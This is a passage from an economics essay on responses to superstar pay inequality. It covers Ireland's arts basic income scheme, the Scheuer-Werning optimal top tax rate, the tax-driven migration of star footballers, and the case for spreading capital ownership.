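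The effect on earnings was smaller. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports that recipients' monthly income from art rose by more than €500 on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. The cost-benefit analysis in the same release is less favourable, with €21.8 million in extra income from art and €19.2 million in lost income from other work over three years, a net gain of €2.6 million.

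The government estimates that the scheme returned €1.39 for every euro spent. This is about €100 million of benefits divided by a net cost of €72 million, after higher tax receipts and lower welfare payments. Almost €80 million of the benefits is the estimated monetary value of better wellbeing, without which the return would be about 28 cents per euro. But most of the scheme's cost is a transfer from taxpayers to artists, not a loss to society, and one of its aims was to make artists' lives more secure.

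Ireland has since made the scheme permanent, but each recipient gets the money for only three years. More than 10,000 people applied for the 2,000 places in 2026. By early December the government had selected 1,247 recipients and was still considering 16 appeals, Baker writes. Some artists will have to wait until 2027 (The Irish Times, *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding*, 2026). The 2027 budget provides €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*, 2026). Paying 10,000 artists would cost about €169 million a year before any savings.

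The scheme protects some artists from low earnings, but the top earners keep everything they make. It also creates a gap of €16,900 a year between artists who differ only in whether the lottery picked them. A larger scheme might have effects that the trial couldn't detect. The payments didn't change the price of commissions, but prices could fall if thousands more artists each worked another 11 hours a week. A guaranteed income would also make it less risky to become an artist, which could add to the crowding that large prizes already cause.

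### How superstar effects change the best top tax rate

Taxes can take money directly from the winners. In *The Taxation of Superstars*, Scheuer and Werning (2016) study superstar effects, where a lead in skill brings a much larger lead in pay. They find that these effects don't justify higher tax rates by themselves, and can justify lower ones.

Their argument builds on a standard formula for the top tax rate that raises the most money. Suppose incomes have a Pareto tail with exponent a, and top earners have an average income of z. The part of that average above the top tax threshold is then z/a. If the government raises the top rate, t, by a small amount x, it collects x × z/a more from each top earner, provided that nobody changes how much they earn. But people who keep less of each extra dollar may earn less. Let e be the percentage by which their income rises when the share they keep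 rises by 1%. Income then falls by e × z × x/(1 − t), and the government loses a fraction t of that. The gain and loss balance when

t = 1 / (1 + a × e).

The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez use a = 1.5 and e = 0.25 for the United States, which gives a top rate of 73%. Scheuer and Werning warn that e may be too low if it is estimated from people who aren't superstars. A singer who practises harder may move to a larger venue, so her income rises by a greater percentage than her effort. Using an estimate of how strongly such effects raise chief executives' pay, they increase e to 0.4, which lowers the best top rate to 62%.

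This calculation takes the existing distribution of income as given. A new technology that creates superstars would also make incomes more unequal, which lowers a and raises the best top rate. In Scheuer and Werning's benchmark case, the two effects cancel out exactly. For example, if recording technology halved a from 3 to 1.5 and doubled e from 0.2 to 0.4, the best top rate would stay at 62.5%. So a government that knew only that AI had strengthened superstar effects wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the top rate.

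The model also leaves out competition between stars. If a singer's extra effort mainly takes an audience from an equally good rival, society loses little when a tax discourages that effort, which is a reason for a higher rate. The formula gives the rate that raises the most revenue, which is the best rate only if the government gives no weight to what the stars lose from the tax.

Stars can also move abroad. Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Saez studied European footballers in *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars* (2013). When a country let foreign players keep 10% more of their pay, the number of foreign players there rose by about 10%. The same change for domestic players raised their number by only 1% or 2%. Taxing the winners is therefore harder for one country alone than for several acting together, although a singer whose audience wants to see her in person still has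 to perform where that audience lives.

### Taxing labour income or spreading ownership

A tax on wages misses stars who, like the founder of Base44, make most of their money from something they own. Scheuer and Slemrod (2019) argue in *Taxation and the superrich* that governments should consider what they tax as well as the rate, especially because capital gains make up a large part of very rich people's taxable income.

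Taxing labour income may also raise too little money. In the earlier example, the top 1% of performers receive 6% of national income, and the richest 1% of the population receive 24% of it from their capital. If nobody changed their behaviour, a 50% tax on the performers' income would raise 3% of national income, and the same tax on the capital income of the richest would raise 12%.

Governments could pay the proceeds out in cash or use them to give people capital of their own. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes with payments that shrink as people earn more, could provide a minimum income as soon as it became law. But he worries that people who can't earn a living would depend on whoever was in power, who could cut the payments. If they owned shares, they would have property rights instead. The shares would take years to produce much income, though, and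 the government might pick companies that later failed. Trammell suggested that the government could raise money through a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and buy the shares on the market, so it wouldn't have to seize any particular company.

Public ownership alone doesn't remove the political risk. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit. Residents have no shares in the fund that they could sell or vote, so they couldn't stop him. Personal shares would be safer from governments, but people short of money might sell them to the rich, which would concentrate ownership again.

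Wider ownership of capital could benefit most people much more than any change in how singers divide their pay. If everyone held an equal share of the capital that the richest 1% own in the example, that capital would pay each person 24% of the average income. Singers' pay would stay as unequal as before, and could become more unequal because more people could afford to sing for very little. But the lowest-paid singers would no longer depend on singing for a living.
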